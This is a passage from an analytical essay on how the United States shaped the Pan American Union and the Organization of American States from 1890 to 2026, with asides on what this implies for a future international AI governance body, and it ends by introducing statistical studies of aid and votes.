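On 14 April 1890 the delegates created the Commercial Bureau of the American Republics to publish information about trade. At first it had no board, and the US Secretary of State, James Blaine, supervised it. He made William Curtis, a US journalist who had helped to organise the conference, its first director.

The other members soon asked for a share in running the bureau. In 1896 their envoys met at the State Department, adopted a report concluding that the founders had meant it to be entirely international, and set up an executive committee. A publication of the International Union of American Republics (1901) lists the Secretary of State, John Hay, as the committee's chairman by right of his office, alongside four Latin American envoys. A conference in Mexico City in 1901–02 replaced the committee with a governing board on which every member's envoy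 in Washington could sit, but the Secretary of State remained chairman.

A seat on that board depended on the US government. Each member was represented by its diplomat accredited to Washington, and only the US government could accept a diplomat's credentials. If the United States refused to recognise a government, that government had no seat of its own, and the other members had no say. This happened to Costa Rica under Federico Tinoco from 1917 to 1919, and to Mexico under Victoriano Huerta in 1913–14 and under Álvaro Obregón from 1920 to 1923. The arrangement probably began as a convenience, since the envoys were already in Washington and cost nothing extra. An AI body that used the ambassadors in its host's capital as its council would save money in the same way, but it would also give the host government the same power over its membership.

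Every director from 1890 to 1946 was a US citizen. William Rockhill, director around 1900, also served as a US negotiator in China during his term. John Barrett, director from 1907 to 1920, had been US minister to four countries. His successor, Leo Rowe, came from the State Department's Latin American division and stayed until his death in 1946. Latin Americans held lower posts; Horacio Guzmán of Nicaragua, for example, was the bureau's secretary in 1901. Many Latin American diplomats liked Rowe, and his long tenure does not prove that Washington imposed him. But the director drafted the organisation's papers, and for more than half a century he had usually made his career in US government service.

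Members paid according to their population, so the United States paid the largest share. The US government also advanced the money for the first year, up to $36,000, and the others repaid their parts. Andrew Carnegie, the steel magnate, who had been a US delegate in 1889, gave about $850,000 of the $1.1 million for the headquarters and its site. The US government contributed $200,000, and the other twenty republics together gave about $50,000. The building opened in 1910, the year the bureau became the Pan American Union. Even without any threat to withhold money, Carnegie's gift made it very unlikely that the organisation would ever move.

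Control of the agenda probably mattered more than money. The conferences met every few years in different capitals, but their programmes came from Washington. The U.S. Department of State, in its 1906 instructions to the US delegates, quoted the rule for that year's meeting, under which the Secretary of State and the envoys in Washington would choose the place and settle the programme. The Pan American Union's *Program and Regulations for the Fifth International American Conference*, prepared for a 1914 meeting that the First World War delayed, lists the Secretary of State, William Jennings Bryan, as chairman of the programme committee. The other eight members were Latin American envoys, including those of Argentina, Brazil and Chile. Mexico, whose government Washington did not recognise at the time, had no member on the committee, but neither did eleven other republics.

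The early programmes were limited to subjects such as sanitation, patents, trade statistics and a railway, and left out US conduct in the Caribbean, even though eight envoys could have outvoted Bryan. The envoys probably avoided the subject because their main job was to stay on good terms with the State Department, whose head was also their chairman. Some governments also wanted to keep their own disputes off the programme, as Chile did with the territory it had won in war.

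The treatment of foreign debts shows how hard such cases are to judge. In 1902 Argentina's foreign minister, Luis María Drago, proposed that no European power should collect a public debt by force. The 1906 conference at Rio de Janeiro referred the subject to the international peace conference at The Hague. That spared Washington an awkward debate, but it also made practical sense, because the creditor governments, absent from Rio, would be at The Hague.

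### What the Union could not discuss

President James Monroe told the US Congress in December 1823 that the United States would treat any new European attempt to colonise or control the independent American states as a danger to itself. He made this statement, the Monroe Doctrine, without consulting the states it was supposed to protect. Central America and Bolivia both instructed their delegates to Panama to get the United States to honour it, but Clay's delegates had orders to stay neutral in the war with Spain.

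In December 1904, Theodore Roosevelt turned the Monroe Doctrine from a rule against European intervention into a justification for US intervention. European warships had blockaded Venezuela two years earlier over unpaid debts, and the Dominican Republic was close to default. Roosevelt announced that "chronic wrongdoing" by a country in the Americas might force the United States to exercise "an international police power", a policy known as the Roosevelt Corollary.

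The United States took over the Dominican customs houses in 1905 and governed Cuba from 1906 to 1909. It kept troops in Nicaragua for most of the period from 1912 to 1933. It occupied the Mexican port of Veracruz in 1914, Haiti from 1915 to 1934, and the Dominican Republic from 1916 to 1924. All these countries belonged to the Washington organisation, which had no authority over political disputes and did nothing. Argentina, Brazil and Chile mediated between the United States and Mexico in 1914, but they did so outside the organisation.

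The Union's rules kept other members from using it to object to these interventions, though it was hardly an instrument of them, since Washington never needed its approval. An international AI body is perhaps more likely to serve a leading state in the same way, by blocking objections. Such a state may gain little from having the body condemn its rivals' models, but a good deal from keeping its own models off the agenda.

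Some of the Union's US supporters saw the problem. Cándida Smith presents Elihu Root, Secretary of State from 1905 to 1909, as the Union's guiding figure, and argues that he knew from experience how readily the executive acted alone and how US firms colluded with corrupt leaders abroad. Root hoped that cultural exchange would teach the US public enough about other countries to hold the executive and the firms to account. This would take time, and weeks after the 1906 conference at Rio, where Root had spoken about respect for the smallest nations, the administration he served sent troops to Cuba.

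### Santiago and Havana

Mexico forced a debate over the rules of membership in 1923 by refusing to attend the conference at Santiago. Washington did not recognise its government, so Mexico had no seat on the board that drew up the conference programme. At the conference, Costa Rica proposed that each government appoint its own representative to the board, who need not be its envoy in Washington. The US delegation resisted, and the delegates agreed on a compromise. Envoys would still make up the board, but a government without one could send a special representative, and the board would elect its own chairman.

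Five years later, at Havana, Mexico went further, proposing special representatives for every government and annual rotation of both the chair and the director's post. TIME's *Pan-American* quotes the Mexican delegate, a Supreme Court judge named Urbina: "we desire to disdiplomatize the Governing Board". A committee unanimously adopted the Mexican proposal on the board, with a Peruvian amendment. The final convention dropped rotation and let each government appoint whomever it liked, including its ambassador, as most continued to do.

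| Year | Who chaired | Who could represent the other members |
|---|---|---|
| 1890 | US Secretary of State, as supervisor | Nobody; there was no board |
| 1896 | US Secretary of State | Four envoys, on an executive committee |
| 1902 | US Secretary of State | Every envoy accredited to Washington |
| 1923 | A chairman elected by the board | The envoy, or a special representative if there was none |
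| 1928 | A chairman elected by the board | Anyone the government appointed |
| 1945 | A chairman elected each year, with no immediate second term | A delegate appointed for the purpose |

Even with the right to elect its chairman, the board kept electing the US Secretary of State for about two decades. Because the votes were free, this could be called leadership, but most of the voters were ambassadors who dealt daily with the man they were electing. The practice ended only after the Second World War. Even then, according to TIME's *The Hemisphere Hail Colombia*, the board first chose another US official, Spruille Braden, who declined because his country had held the post too often. The board elected a Colombian instead.

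The Havana convention also barred the Union from political functions. Both Latin American governments and Washington had reason to want this. A political Union under a US chairman might have endorsed US interventions, but it might also have condemned them. The convention needed ratification by every member and never formally came into force, although the members followed its main terms.

Criticism was harder to keep out of the conferences themselves. While delegates met in Havana, US marines were fighting Augusto Sandino's rebels in Nicaragua, and Gustavo Guerrero of El Salvador proposed a declaration that no state had the right to intervene in another's internal affairs. Many delegations supported it. Charles Evans Hughes, the former Secretary of State who led the US delegation, replied that a government must be able to protect its citizens where order had broken down, which he called "interposition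 of a temporary character". The declaration would have meant nothing without general agreement. Guerrero withdrew it, and the conference postponed the subject to its next meeting.

### Why Washington accepted non-intervention

The next meeting was at Montevideo in December 1933, nine months after Franklin Roosevelt had promised a "good neighbor" policy in his inaugural address. The delegates adopted a convention whose eighth article denies any state the right to intervene in the internal or external affairs of another. Roosevelt's Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, signed it with a reservation that kept whatever rights international law allowed. At Buenos Aires in 1936, the United States accepted without reservation a protocol that ruled out intervention "directly or indirectly, and for whatever reason", and the Senate approved it.

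On paper this completely reversed the Roosevelt Corollary. If pressure from the members produced the change, then a weak organisation can in time restrain a strong host, but the treaties are much weaker evidence of that if Washington had simply lost interest in intervening.

By the time the United States signed the non-intervention treaties of 1933 and 1936, its interests had changed. Theodore Roosevelt's corollary to the Monroe Doctrine was meant to keep European creditors and navies out of the Caribbean, and after 1918 no European power was likely to intervene there. Occupations were expensive, and the war against Sandino in Nicaragua was unpopular in the United States. A State Department memorandum of 1928, which the Hoover administration published in 1930, argued that the Monroe Doctrine did not justify the corollary. The marines left the Dominican Republic in 1924 and Nicaragua in January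 1933, before Franklin Roosevelt took office and before either treaty. US exports to Latin America had fallen by about three-quarters since 1929, and Cordell Hull, Roosevelt's secretary of state, wanted trade agreements. By 1936 Roosevelt also wanted friendly neighbours in case of a war in Europe.

All this explains why the troops came home, but not why the United States bound itself by treaty, which Hoover had avoided and Hughes had fought at Havana. At Montevideo every other delegation wanted the article, and Hull needed their votes for his own resolution on lower tariffs. Mexico proposed the stricter text of 1936. Many Latin American states had also joined the League of Nations, where the United States had no seat, so they had another place to meet if the Pan-American conferences became pointless. The reform of 1923 also helped them. Mexico had stayed away from that year's conference because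 the United States did not recognise its government, but in 1933 the unrecognised Cuban government of Ramón Grau San Martín sent delegates to Montevideo, who used the conference to attack US policy towards their country.

The members' pressure therefore seems to have shaped the promise more than the policy behind it. They got a clear legal rule when the United States had least to lose by accepting it. Under Ikenberry's theory, this would be a case of a leading state accepting limits in return for lasting co-operation. Stone would expect the rule to hold in ordinary times and give way when Washington saw a vital interest at stake.

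The first tests of the non-intervention commitment had mixed results. When Hull signed at Montevideo, US warships were stationed around Cuba and the US government was withholding recognition from President Grau's government, which fell a month later. In 1938 Mexico seized the property of US oil companies. The US government demanded compensation and put pressure on Mexico's silver sales, but it sent no troops, and the two countries settled the claims in the early 1940s.

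In 1944 Washington refused to recognise Argentina's military government, which it suspected of sympathy with the Axis. That October, Argentina asked the Union's board to call a meeting of foreign ministers to hear its case, but the board put the request off. The United States and Mexico then arranged a conference in Mexico City for the republics that were co-operating in the war, which left Argentina out. The delegates offered to take Argentina back if it declared war on the Axis, and it did so in March 1945. Under the reformed rules, Washington could no longer take away Argentina's seat on the board, but it could still help move the discussion to a conference where Argentina had no seat.

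## Votes and interventions: the Organization of American States since 1948

By 1945 the American republics had agreed not to intervene in one another's affairs, but they had no procedure for acting together against a government most of them considered dangerous. They created one in the Inter-American Treaty of Reciprocal Assistance of 1947, known as the Rio Treaty. In 1948 they signed the Charter that turned the Pan American Union system into the Organization of American States. Members' votes under these two treaties are the longest public record of where the United States and its neighbours disagreed.

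### Equal votes and a two-thirds majority

Delegates adopted the Rio Treaty on 2 September 1947, and it came into force on 3 December 1948, according to the OAS's *Inter-American Treaty of Reciprocal Assistance*. An armed attack on one party counts as an attack on all. The parties may also respond to any other situation that might endanger the peace of the Americas, a phrase wide enough to cover a revolution inside one country. Their foreign ministers then meet and choose from measures ranging from recalling ambassadors and cutting off trade to using force. The encyclopedia article *Inter‐American Treaty of Reciprocal Assistance* explains that two-thirds of the parties can decide on collective action, but no country has to use force without its consent. The other measures bind all parties, including those that voted against them.

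The OAS Charter forbids any state or group of states to intervene in another's affairs for any reason, by force or by economic pressure. It makes an exception for measures under the peace and security treaties. The US government would therefore break the Charter by landing marines on its own, but could at least claim the landing was lawful if fourteen of the twenty-one members voted for it. This gave it a reason to seek votes. Eight governments could block such a measure by voting against it or abstaining.

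The same article of the current OAS Charter commits members to representative democracy and gives every state the right to choose its political system without external interference, so both sides in a dispute over a rigged election can cite it.

No member of the OAS has a veto. World Politics Review's *Conflict Resolution in the Americas* notes that the organisation has no equivalent of the UN Security Council and that St Lucia's vote counts as much as Brazil's. It also calls the OAS weak by design, because members usually work by consensus and a determined minority can prevent action.

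The Charter kept the secretariat in Washington, but US citizens no longer ran it. Every Secretary General has come from another member country, although the deputy was a US citizen for the first twenty years. The United States paid about two-thirds of the regular budget in the early decades and nearly 60% in the 2010s. In 2013 the US Congress told the State Department to seek dues under which no member paid more than half the budget, and the US share is now roughly half. Congress wanted to save money, but the lower share also weakened any US threat to stop paying.

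### Guatemala, Cuba and the Dominican Republic, 1954–65

The US government wanted the Tenth Inter-American Conference, held in Caracas in March 1954, to adopt an anti-communist resolution aimed at Guatemala. The country's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, had communist allies and had taken land from the United Fruit Company, a US firm. Latin American governments expected to discuss economics, but the United States persuaded the organising committee to put the resolution first, according to the encyclopedia article *Caracas Conference (1954)*.

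The Tenth Inter-American Conference's *Declaration of Solidarity* (1954) described communist control of any American state as a threat to the peace of the whole hemisphere. The US draft treated such control as grounds for action, but the final text called only for a meeting to consider action. According to a note to the declaration, 17 states voted in favour, Guatemala voted against, and Mexico and Argentina abstained. Costa Rica, which had stayed away because the Venezuelan dictatorship was hosting the conference, later told Washington that it supported the text.

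In May, Henry Holland, the Assistant Secretary of State for the region, told colleagues that he had authority to seek OAS action against Guatemala. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting* (1954) record his view that any step would have disadvantages, but that doing nothing would amount to admitting US powerlessness. The OAS Council called a meeting of foreign ministers for July. Before that date, a small exile army organised by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) invaded and Árbenz resigned, and the ministers never met. President Eisenhower had approved the covert operation in August 1953, months before the Caracas vote, which gave him political cover for a decision he had already taken.

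In January 1962, nine months after the failed US-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs, foreign ministers met at Punta del Este in Uruguay. Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, wanted them to exclude Fidel Castro's government from the OAS. Everyone except Cuba agreed that Marxism-Leninism was incompatible with the inter-American system, but exclusion won only 14 votes. Cuba voted against, and Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico abstained, several of them because the Charter said nothing about excluding a member. The six abstaining countries had about two-thirds of Latin America's population.

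Rusk needed 14 votes, and losing any one supporter would have defeated the resolution. Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy who attended, later wrote that Haiti's foreign minister openly linked his country's vote to US aid. The US delegation gave in and agreed to resume aid for the airport at Port-au-Prince.

Venezuela then found a cache of weapons on its coast and traced it to Cuba. In July 1964 the ministers voted 15 to 4 to require every member to break off diplomatic relations and most trade with Cuba. Bolivia, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay voted against, and Venezuela, as the complainant, had no vote. Bolivia, Chile and Uruguay complied within a few months, but Mexico kept its embassy in Havana and the OAS did nothing about it. US officials privately saw some use in having one friendly government represented there.

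On 28 April 1965, US marines landed in the Dominican Republic, where supporters of a deposed elected president were fighting the army. President Lyndon Johnson first said the troops were there to protect foreigners, then that they were there to prevent a second communist state. The OAS heard of the landing after it had begun. On 6 May, with thousands of US soldiers already ashore, the foreign ministers' meeting voted 14 to 5 to create an inter-American force. Chile, Ecuador, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay voted against, and Venezuela abstained.

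The fourteen votes for the force included that of the Dominican delegate, whose government had collapsed, and the motion would have failed without him. Brazil supplied the force's commander and over a thousand men, and five other countries sent smaller contingents. Fewer than 2,000 of the troops were Latin American, compared with more than 20,000 from the United States at the peak. The vote turned an unlawful intervention into an OAS operation but changed little on the ground. It gave other governments some part in the settlement, and the last foreign troops left in September 1966 after an election.

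### Votes that Washington lost or could not steer

At a meeting in Quito in November 1974, 12 governments voted to lift the sanctions on Cuba, 3 voted against and 6, including the United States, abstained. The motion had a majority but fell two votes short of the required two-thirds, the same threshold that applied to imposing sanctions. The next year, at San José, members voted by 16 to 3 to let each government decide whether to keep the sanctions, with the United States voting in favour.

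In June 1979, with the Sandinista rebels close to defeating Nicaragua's dictator, Anastasio Somoza, the Carter administration wanted Somoza out but did not want the Sandinistas to take power alone. Cyrus Vance, the Secretary of State, proposed an inter-American peace force. The proposal recalled the 1965 intervention in the Dominican Republic, and it drew so little support that the United States dropped it. The OAS foreign ministers instead called for Somoza's immediate replacement, by 17 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions. The United States voted with the majority, so the count alone looks like a US success. Somoza fled in July and the Sandinistas took over.

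US troops invaded Panama on 20 December 1989 to remove its military ruler, Manuel Noriega. The OAS had criticised Noriega for annulling an election that May and had tried unsuccessfully to negotiate his departure. Two days after the invasion the Permanent Council, on which every member sits, voted 20 to 1, with several abstentions, to deplore it and call for the troops to withdraw. The United States cast the only vote against, and captured Noriega twelve days later.

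In 2005 the United States first backed Francisco Flores, a former president of El Salvador, for Secretary General, and then Luis Ernesto Derbez, Mexico's foreign minister. Most of South America backed José Miguel Insulza of Chile. Five secret ballots on 11 April all ended 17 to 17. Condoleezza Rice, the Secretary of State, then helped to arrange Derbez's withdrawal, and the members elected Insulza in May with 31 votes. Observers called it the first time a US-backed candidate had lost. In return, Insulza said publicly that the OAS should hold elected governments to account if they did not govern democratically, which most people took to mean Venezuela.

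The exclusion of Cuba's government lasted until June 2009. Most Latin American governments wanted to lift it without conditions, but the Obama administration opposed this. The General Assembly cancelled the 1962 resolution by consensus. It made Cuba's return depend on a request from Havana and a dialogue in line with OAS principles, but Cuba did not ask to return.

| Year and subject | What the US government wanted | For–against–abstaining | Dissenters | Result |
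|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954, Guatemala | Grounds for joint action | 17–1–2 | Guatemala against; Argentina and Mexico abstained | Declaration in a weaker form |
| 1962, Cuba | Exclusion from the OAS | 14–1–6 | Cuba against; Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico abstained | Exclusion, with no vote to spare |
| 1964, Cuba | Compulsory sanctions | 15–4–0 | Bolivia, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay | Sanctions, which Mexico ignored |
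| 1965, Dominican Republic | OAS approval after landing troops | 14–5–1 | Chile, Ecuador, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay against; Venezuela abstained | OAS force, mostly of US troops |
| 1979, Nicaragua | A peace force | No vote on the force; 17–2–5 to replace Somoza | Nicaragua and Paraguay against the replacement | No force |
| 1989, Panama | No censure of its invasion | 20–1, with abstentions | United States | Censure, which the United States ignored |
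| 2005, Secretary General | Flores, then Derbez | 17–17, five times | Secret ballot | Insulza elected in a later vote |
| 2009, Cuba | Conditions for Cuba's return | Consensus | None recorded | Exclusion lifted, conditions attached |

By the first question of the dominance test, the United States did not dominate these votes. It won in 1962, 1964 and 1965 because two-thirds of the governments voted with it, and when most governments disagreed with it, as over the peace force and Panama, they prevailed in the chamber. However, this result is based on the number of governments, not the number of people they governed. Many were small dictatorships in Central America and the Caribbean that feared Castro as much as Washington did, and most Latin Americans lived in countries that declined to support excluding Cuba.

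The OAS fares less well on the power to block. The United States could not veto anything alone, but with a few partners it could prevent a two-thirds majority, and where members insisted on consensus, as in 2009, it could hold out for conditions. Other members can also block decisions. In July 2024 the United States and four South American governments proposed that Venezuela publish its detailed election results. The proposal failed, one vote short of the 18 it needed. MercoPress' *OAS fails to pass resolution calling for transparency in Venezuela* (2024) gives the count as 17 in favour, none against, 11 abstentions and 5 absences.

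Leaving the OAS requires little more than two years' notice. Venezuela's government announced its withdrawal in 2017, and Nicaragua completed its own in 2023. The heavier penalties for defying Washington came from outside the organisation, through trade, aid and sometimes invasion, and a member would have faced them whether it stayed or left.

The United States could often get OAS approval for what it meant to do anyway, and the OAS could not stop it when members refused. The votes do not establish that it dominated the organization. An AI body in the same position might endorse a leading state's emergency measures after the fact and have no effect on measures it condemned.

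### How far a vote can show earlier pressure

Documents describe a good deal of bargaining before the 17 to 1 vote at Caracas. *Fracas in Caracas*, a 2010 article, reports that vote-buying was rampant and that Washington made concessions worth hundreds of millions of dollars to individual countries. It also finds that intense Latin American opposition led to the amendments to the US text. In its own delegation report, the US State Department admitted that the United States supported a special economic conference, to be held later that year, partly because it was concerned about the coming vote on communism.

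Delegates' remarks suggest the same. Time reported that a Uruguayan told the conference his country had voted for the resolution "without joy", and several others sounded uneasy about supporting it. *Swearing Off Communism at Caracas* (1954), a press article, reports another Latin American diplomat's joke that with enough pressure the United States could get the conference to declare that two and two make five.

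None of this shows how many votes the pressure changed. The governments of Nicaragua and the Dominican Republic detested Árbenz and would have voted against him without any concessions. Other governments may also have won concessions for votes they already meant to cast. The Caracas resolution could have lost any one supporter and still passed. Close votes are easier to interpret. The resolution at Punta del Este in 1962 needed all fourteen of its votes, so Haiti could demand something in return for its support, and Schlesinger's account of the bargain explains how the resolution got the fourteenth.

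Secret ballots can also help show whether the United States pressures members, because a government cannot easily punish votes it cannot see. In 2005, half the members voted against the US-backed candidate in each of five ballots held on one day. If governments opposed the United States more often in secret votes than in open votes on similar matters, that would be good evidence of pressure. But the OAS uses secret ballots to elect officials, not to decide on sanctions or troops, so its secret and open votes are only loosely comparable.

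The voting record also leaves out motions that nobody proposed. After US troops invaded Grenada, a small Caribbean member, in October 1983, the Permanent Council debated the invasion but adopted no resolution. The UN General Assembly deplored it by 108 votes to 9. Several Caribbean governments had asked for the invasion and taken part in it, so the lack of a resolution partly reflects a real division within the region. Members may also have been reluctant to hold a vote against the United States, which hosts the organization, whether they expected to win or lose.

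### What the smaller members gained

Members created the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights in 1959, partly with Cuba and the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo in mind. Its seven commissioners sit as individuals rather than as government delegates, and it takes complaints from citizens against their own states. In September 1979 it visited Argentina, where the military government was abducting and killing its opponents, and took statements from thousands of relatives. Its report the next year made the disappearances much harder to deny. The junta was anti-communist and had supporters in Washington, so an organisation that only served US Cold War aims would be very unlikely to have produced it.

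The commission has also examined US conduct, including the detention of prisoners during the Grenada invasion and at Guantánamo Bay. The United States has never accepted the jurisdiction of the related Inter-American Court, so it can ignore the commission's findings. In March 2017 it boycotted the commission's hearings in Washington. *Challenges for critical human rights institutions in the Americas* (Oxford University Press, 2017) reports that no US government had done this before.

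The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which began in 1902 as a sanitary bureau in Washington, brought more tangible benefits. It helped rid the Americas of smallpox by 1971 and of polio by 1994. Since the late 1970s its Revolving Fund has pooled members' vaccine orders, so that a small island pays the same price as a large country. Members can also borrow from the fund to avoid delays in buying vaccines. US citizens ran PAHO until 1959, and every director since has come from elsewhere.

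PAHO has also come under US pressure. It acted as an intermediary when Brazil hired thousands of Cuban doctors in the 2010s, an arrangement that Washington regards as forced labour. In 2020 the first Trump administration withheld US dues until PAHO agreed to an outside review. Caribbean National Weekly's *Former PAHO officials slapped with US visa sanctions over Cuban medical missions* reports that the second Trump administration has since revoked the visas of former PAHO officials involved. PAHO's vaccine fund kept operating throughout, which suggests that a technical service can survive a political quarrel if the leading state has no interest in ending the service.

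Frank Mora and Josué Fiallo, former ambassadors to the OAS from the United States and the Dominican Republic, give more recent examples in *The OAS's Existential Challenge*, published in Americas Quarterly. OAS observers stayed in Guatemala in 2023 when prosecutors tried to annul an election, and OAS mediators have kept a border dispute between Belize and Guatemala from escalating. They argue that a small country can use the organisation to build a coalition, slow down a unilateral move and make a larger state explain itself in front of others. Both writers have worked in the system they defend, but their examples are specific, and the United States did have to explain itself over Panama.

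### Latin American bodies without the United States

Latin American governments have also founded organisations that exclude the United States, as Bolívar had intended. Twelve South American states signed the treaty of the Union of South American Nations (UNASUR) in 2008. That September, UNASUR helped calm a violent dispute between Bolivia's government and its eastern provinces, and the United States took no part in the talks.

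UNASUR excluded the United States, but its members remained rivals. It took decisions by consensus, and after January 2017 its members could not agree on a new secretary general because Venezuela and its allies blocked the candidate that most of them wanted. Conservative governments had also come to see the body as a project of the left. In April 2018 six members, including Brazil and Argentina, suspended their participation. Ecuador, which had built the headquarters near Quito, asked for the building back and then left, so a small host country could do as much damage as a large one.

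The Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC), founded in 2011, includes every country in the Americas except the United States and Canada. It has no treaty, permanent staff or budget, and its chair rotates each year, so a leading state would gain little by controlling it. CELAC can also do little itself, although it gives the region a joint forum with China and the European Union. Brazil stayed away from 2020 to 2023 under a conservative president. CELAC has not become a serious alternative to the OAS for inspecting elections or hearing human rights complaints, so members unhappy with US influence have had no comparable body to turn to.

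### The OAS in 2025 and 2026

The March 2025 contest for Secretary General again went against the candidate closer to Washington. Perina, writing before the election, described two main candidacies that reflected the region's divisions. Paraguay's foreign minister, Rubén Ramírez Lezcano, had courted the Trump administration. Albert Ramdin, the foreign minister of Suriname, had the support of the Caribbean states. Fourteen of the members belong to the Caribbean Community, and a candidate needs eighteen votes. Ramírez Lezcano withdrew days before the vote, after Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay endorsed Ramdin, and the members elected Ramdin by acclamation.

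President Trump had ordered a review of US membership of all international organisations that February. Mora recounts that Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau told the OAS General Assembly in June that the review included the OAS, and that Washington would "reconsider the substantial investment our taxpayers make here" unless the organisation proved its relevance. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies. They included the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Pan American Institute of Geography and History, a specialised agency of the OAS, but not the OAS itself.

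Four days before that order, US forces had struck targets in Venezuela, seized President Nicolás Maduro and flown him to New York for trial. The Permanent Council met on 6 January. Brazil, Colombia and Mexico condemned the operation, while Argentina and Paraguay welcomed Maduro's removal. The Council passed no resolution. In 1989 it had voted 20 to 1 to deplore the US invasion of Panama, two days after US forces went in to remove another unpopular ruler, Manuel Noriega.

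Fear of Washington and a change in what members want may each explain some of the difference. Many governments had refused to recognise Maduro's claim to have won the 2024 election, and several had moved to the right. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that ideological polarisation has made it harder to reach a common agenda since the early 2000s. Without a vote, nobody can tell how many governments would have condemned the operation.

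The US government also used its position as funder. By June 2026 it had not paid that year's contribution of about $47 million, close to half of the organisation's running costs, according to an AFP report in La Nación, *Momentos turbulentos en la OEA, a una semana de su asamblea general* (2026). A source on the Council compared the delay to a sword of Damocles and said it forced the organisation to borrow internally. Mora and Fiallo write that the administration's proposed 2027 budget includes no money for the assessed contribution. A State Department spokesman told AFP that the OAS was among seven organisations the United States still meant to fund.

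These accounts may be compatible. The budget contains no line for the OAS, but it requests $5 billion for an "America First" fund from which the State Department could pay international bodies as it chose. This would turn an assessed contribution into something close to an earmarked one. The State Department could pay for the parts of the OAS that it liked and could always threaten to withhold the rest. An AI body that relied on one government's annual appropriation could be treated the same way, whatever its charter said about dues.

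Washington could also use its control of visas to put pressure on international organizations. During a dispute with Colombia over deportation flights in January 2025, it reportedly revoked the visas of Colombians who worked for international institutions based in the United States. The Wilson Center described employees pulled off planes or stranded in third countries, although they were neither migrants nor Colombian officials. In June 2026 the State Department revoked the visa of Xaviera Jessurun, Ramdin's chief of staff, which ended her time at the OAS. The department cited a corruption investigation in Suriname, and Caribbean National Weekly reports that colleagues had expected her to leave anyway. Wilkinson (2026) asked in *U.S. cancels visa of top Caribbean official at OAS* whether the aim was to remove Ramdin or to make him comply.

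Caribbean ambassadors accused the US ambassador, Leandro Rizzuto, of demanding a permanent office in the OAS headquarters and a seat in Secretary General Ramdin's private meetings with other delegations, according to Caribbean Life's *Major row at Organization of American States as US exerts pressure* (2026). The OAS replied that its Charter forbids officials to take instructions from any government. Ramdin denied allegations of nepotism and mismanagement and offered to discuss an independent inquiry. Argentina was among the governments that shared the White House's concerns, according to Idiart's *Desafíos regionales, turbulencias internas y el rol de la Argentina* (2026). Ramdin was still in office on 23 November, when he met the Dominican president, as Diario Libre's *Abinader recibe al secretario de la OEA* (2026) reports.

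The Council's votes that summer were mixed. AFP reports that Rizzuto derailed a proposal on the rights of people of African descent when the Council was close to consensus. He then demanded that the World Health Organization and CELAC be removed from the guest list for the General Assembly, and lost several votes in a row by wide margins. In August the United States and four Latin American governments proposed an emergency meeting of foreign ministers on Nicaragua, whose president, Daniel Ortega, had vowed to end elections. The Council approved the meeting 29 to 1, with Brazil against and Mexico abstaining, according to Catholic World Report's *OAS council approves call for foreign ministers’ meeting on Nicaragua crackdown*. Ramdin also supported the pressure on Ortega, and with so little disagreement this looks like leadership.

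The Rio Treaty came back into use on 20 November 2026, this time against organised crime. Twelve governments, including the United States, asked for a meeting of foreign ministers to consider joint measures. El Mostrador's *Secretismo de Estado* (2026) credits the initiative to Chile and links it to the Shield of the Americas, a US-led security grouping. Revetria (2026), in *¿Qué es el TIAR y por qué buscan activarlo*, reports a vote of 14 in favour, with Brazil and Uruguay against and the Bahamas abstaining. Rijo (2026), in *No asimilar delincuencia con terrorismo*, reports that Uruguay's ambassador, Edison Lanza, argued that the treaty does not cover internal security or police work under judicial control.

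Cerdas (2026) explains in *Miembros de la OEA intensifican la lucha conjunta contra el crimen organizado* that only the treaty's 18 active parties could vote. Mexico, which opposed the move, had given up its vote by leaving the treaty in protest at its Cold War character, and Canada had never joined. The sponsors might also have won a vote in the full Council, but using the treaty let them avoid one. The resolution covers only measures short of armed force, which bind even the parties that vote against them if two-thirds, or 12 of the 18, approve. The ministers must meet by early February 2027. If the fourteen governments vote together at that meeting, they can oblige Brazil and Uruguay to take part.

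## Statistical studies of powerful states in international organisations

International lenders decide who gets a loan, on what conditions and how fast, and they make far more of these decisions than the OAS holds votes. Researchers have tested whether these decisions favour a powerful member, even where no official admits any favouritism.

### How researchers measure influence

Researchers measure what the organisation does, such as how much it lends to each country each year, and how useful each country is to the powerful state. They then control for legitimate reasons to lend, such as poverty or debt, and check whether usefulness still predicts lending.

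Suppose a country normally receives $40 million a year from a development bank, but $60 million in each of two years when Washington needs its vote. Payments to comparable countries rise from $40 million to $45 million a year over the same period. The general increase explains $5 million of the extra $20 million, so the estimated favour is $15 million a year. Researchers make this comparison across thousands of country-years. It can still mislead if, for example, the country also elected a reforming government at the start of those two years, because the bank may have paid more because of the reforms.

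Researchers usually measure a country's political closeness to the United States by its votes in the UN General Assembly. Since 1983 the US State Department has listed about ten to fifteen votes in each session that it considers important. A country scores 1 for voting with the United States, 0 for voting against it and 0.5 for abstaining or being absent. Its score for the year is the average across these votes.

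### IMF loans and UN votes

The political scientist Strom Thacker used this scale in 1999 to study IMF loans to 87 developing countries between 1985 and 1994, allowing for each country's debt, income, balance of payments and record of default. A country's position on the scale did not clearly predict a loan over the whole period, but movement towards the United States did. For an otherwise average country with a score of 0.5, the estimated chance of a loan in a given year was about 10% if its votes stayed the same, 18% if it moved to 0.75, and 5% if it moved to 0.25. US exports to a country and US investment there made no clear difference.

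Thacker measured the votes before the loans, so the loans could not have caused the votes, but something else could have caused both. Argentina moved its UN votes sharply towards the United States in the early 1990s, and a former adviser to its foreign minister later confirmed that the two governments had been in direct contact about important resolutions. But Argentina was also selling state companies and cutting tariffs at the time, and the IMF would have favoured those policies however Argentina voted at the UN.

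### The Security Council as a near-experiment

The UN Security Council offers a better test because a country's usefulness there rises and falls on fixed dates. Ten of its fifteen members serve two-year terms and cannot stand for immediate re-election. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) compared the aid that developing countries received during their terms with what they received at other times.

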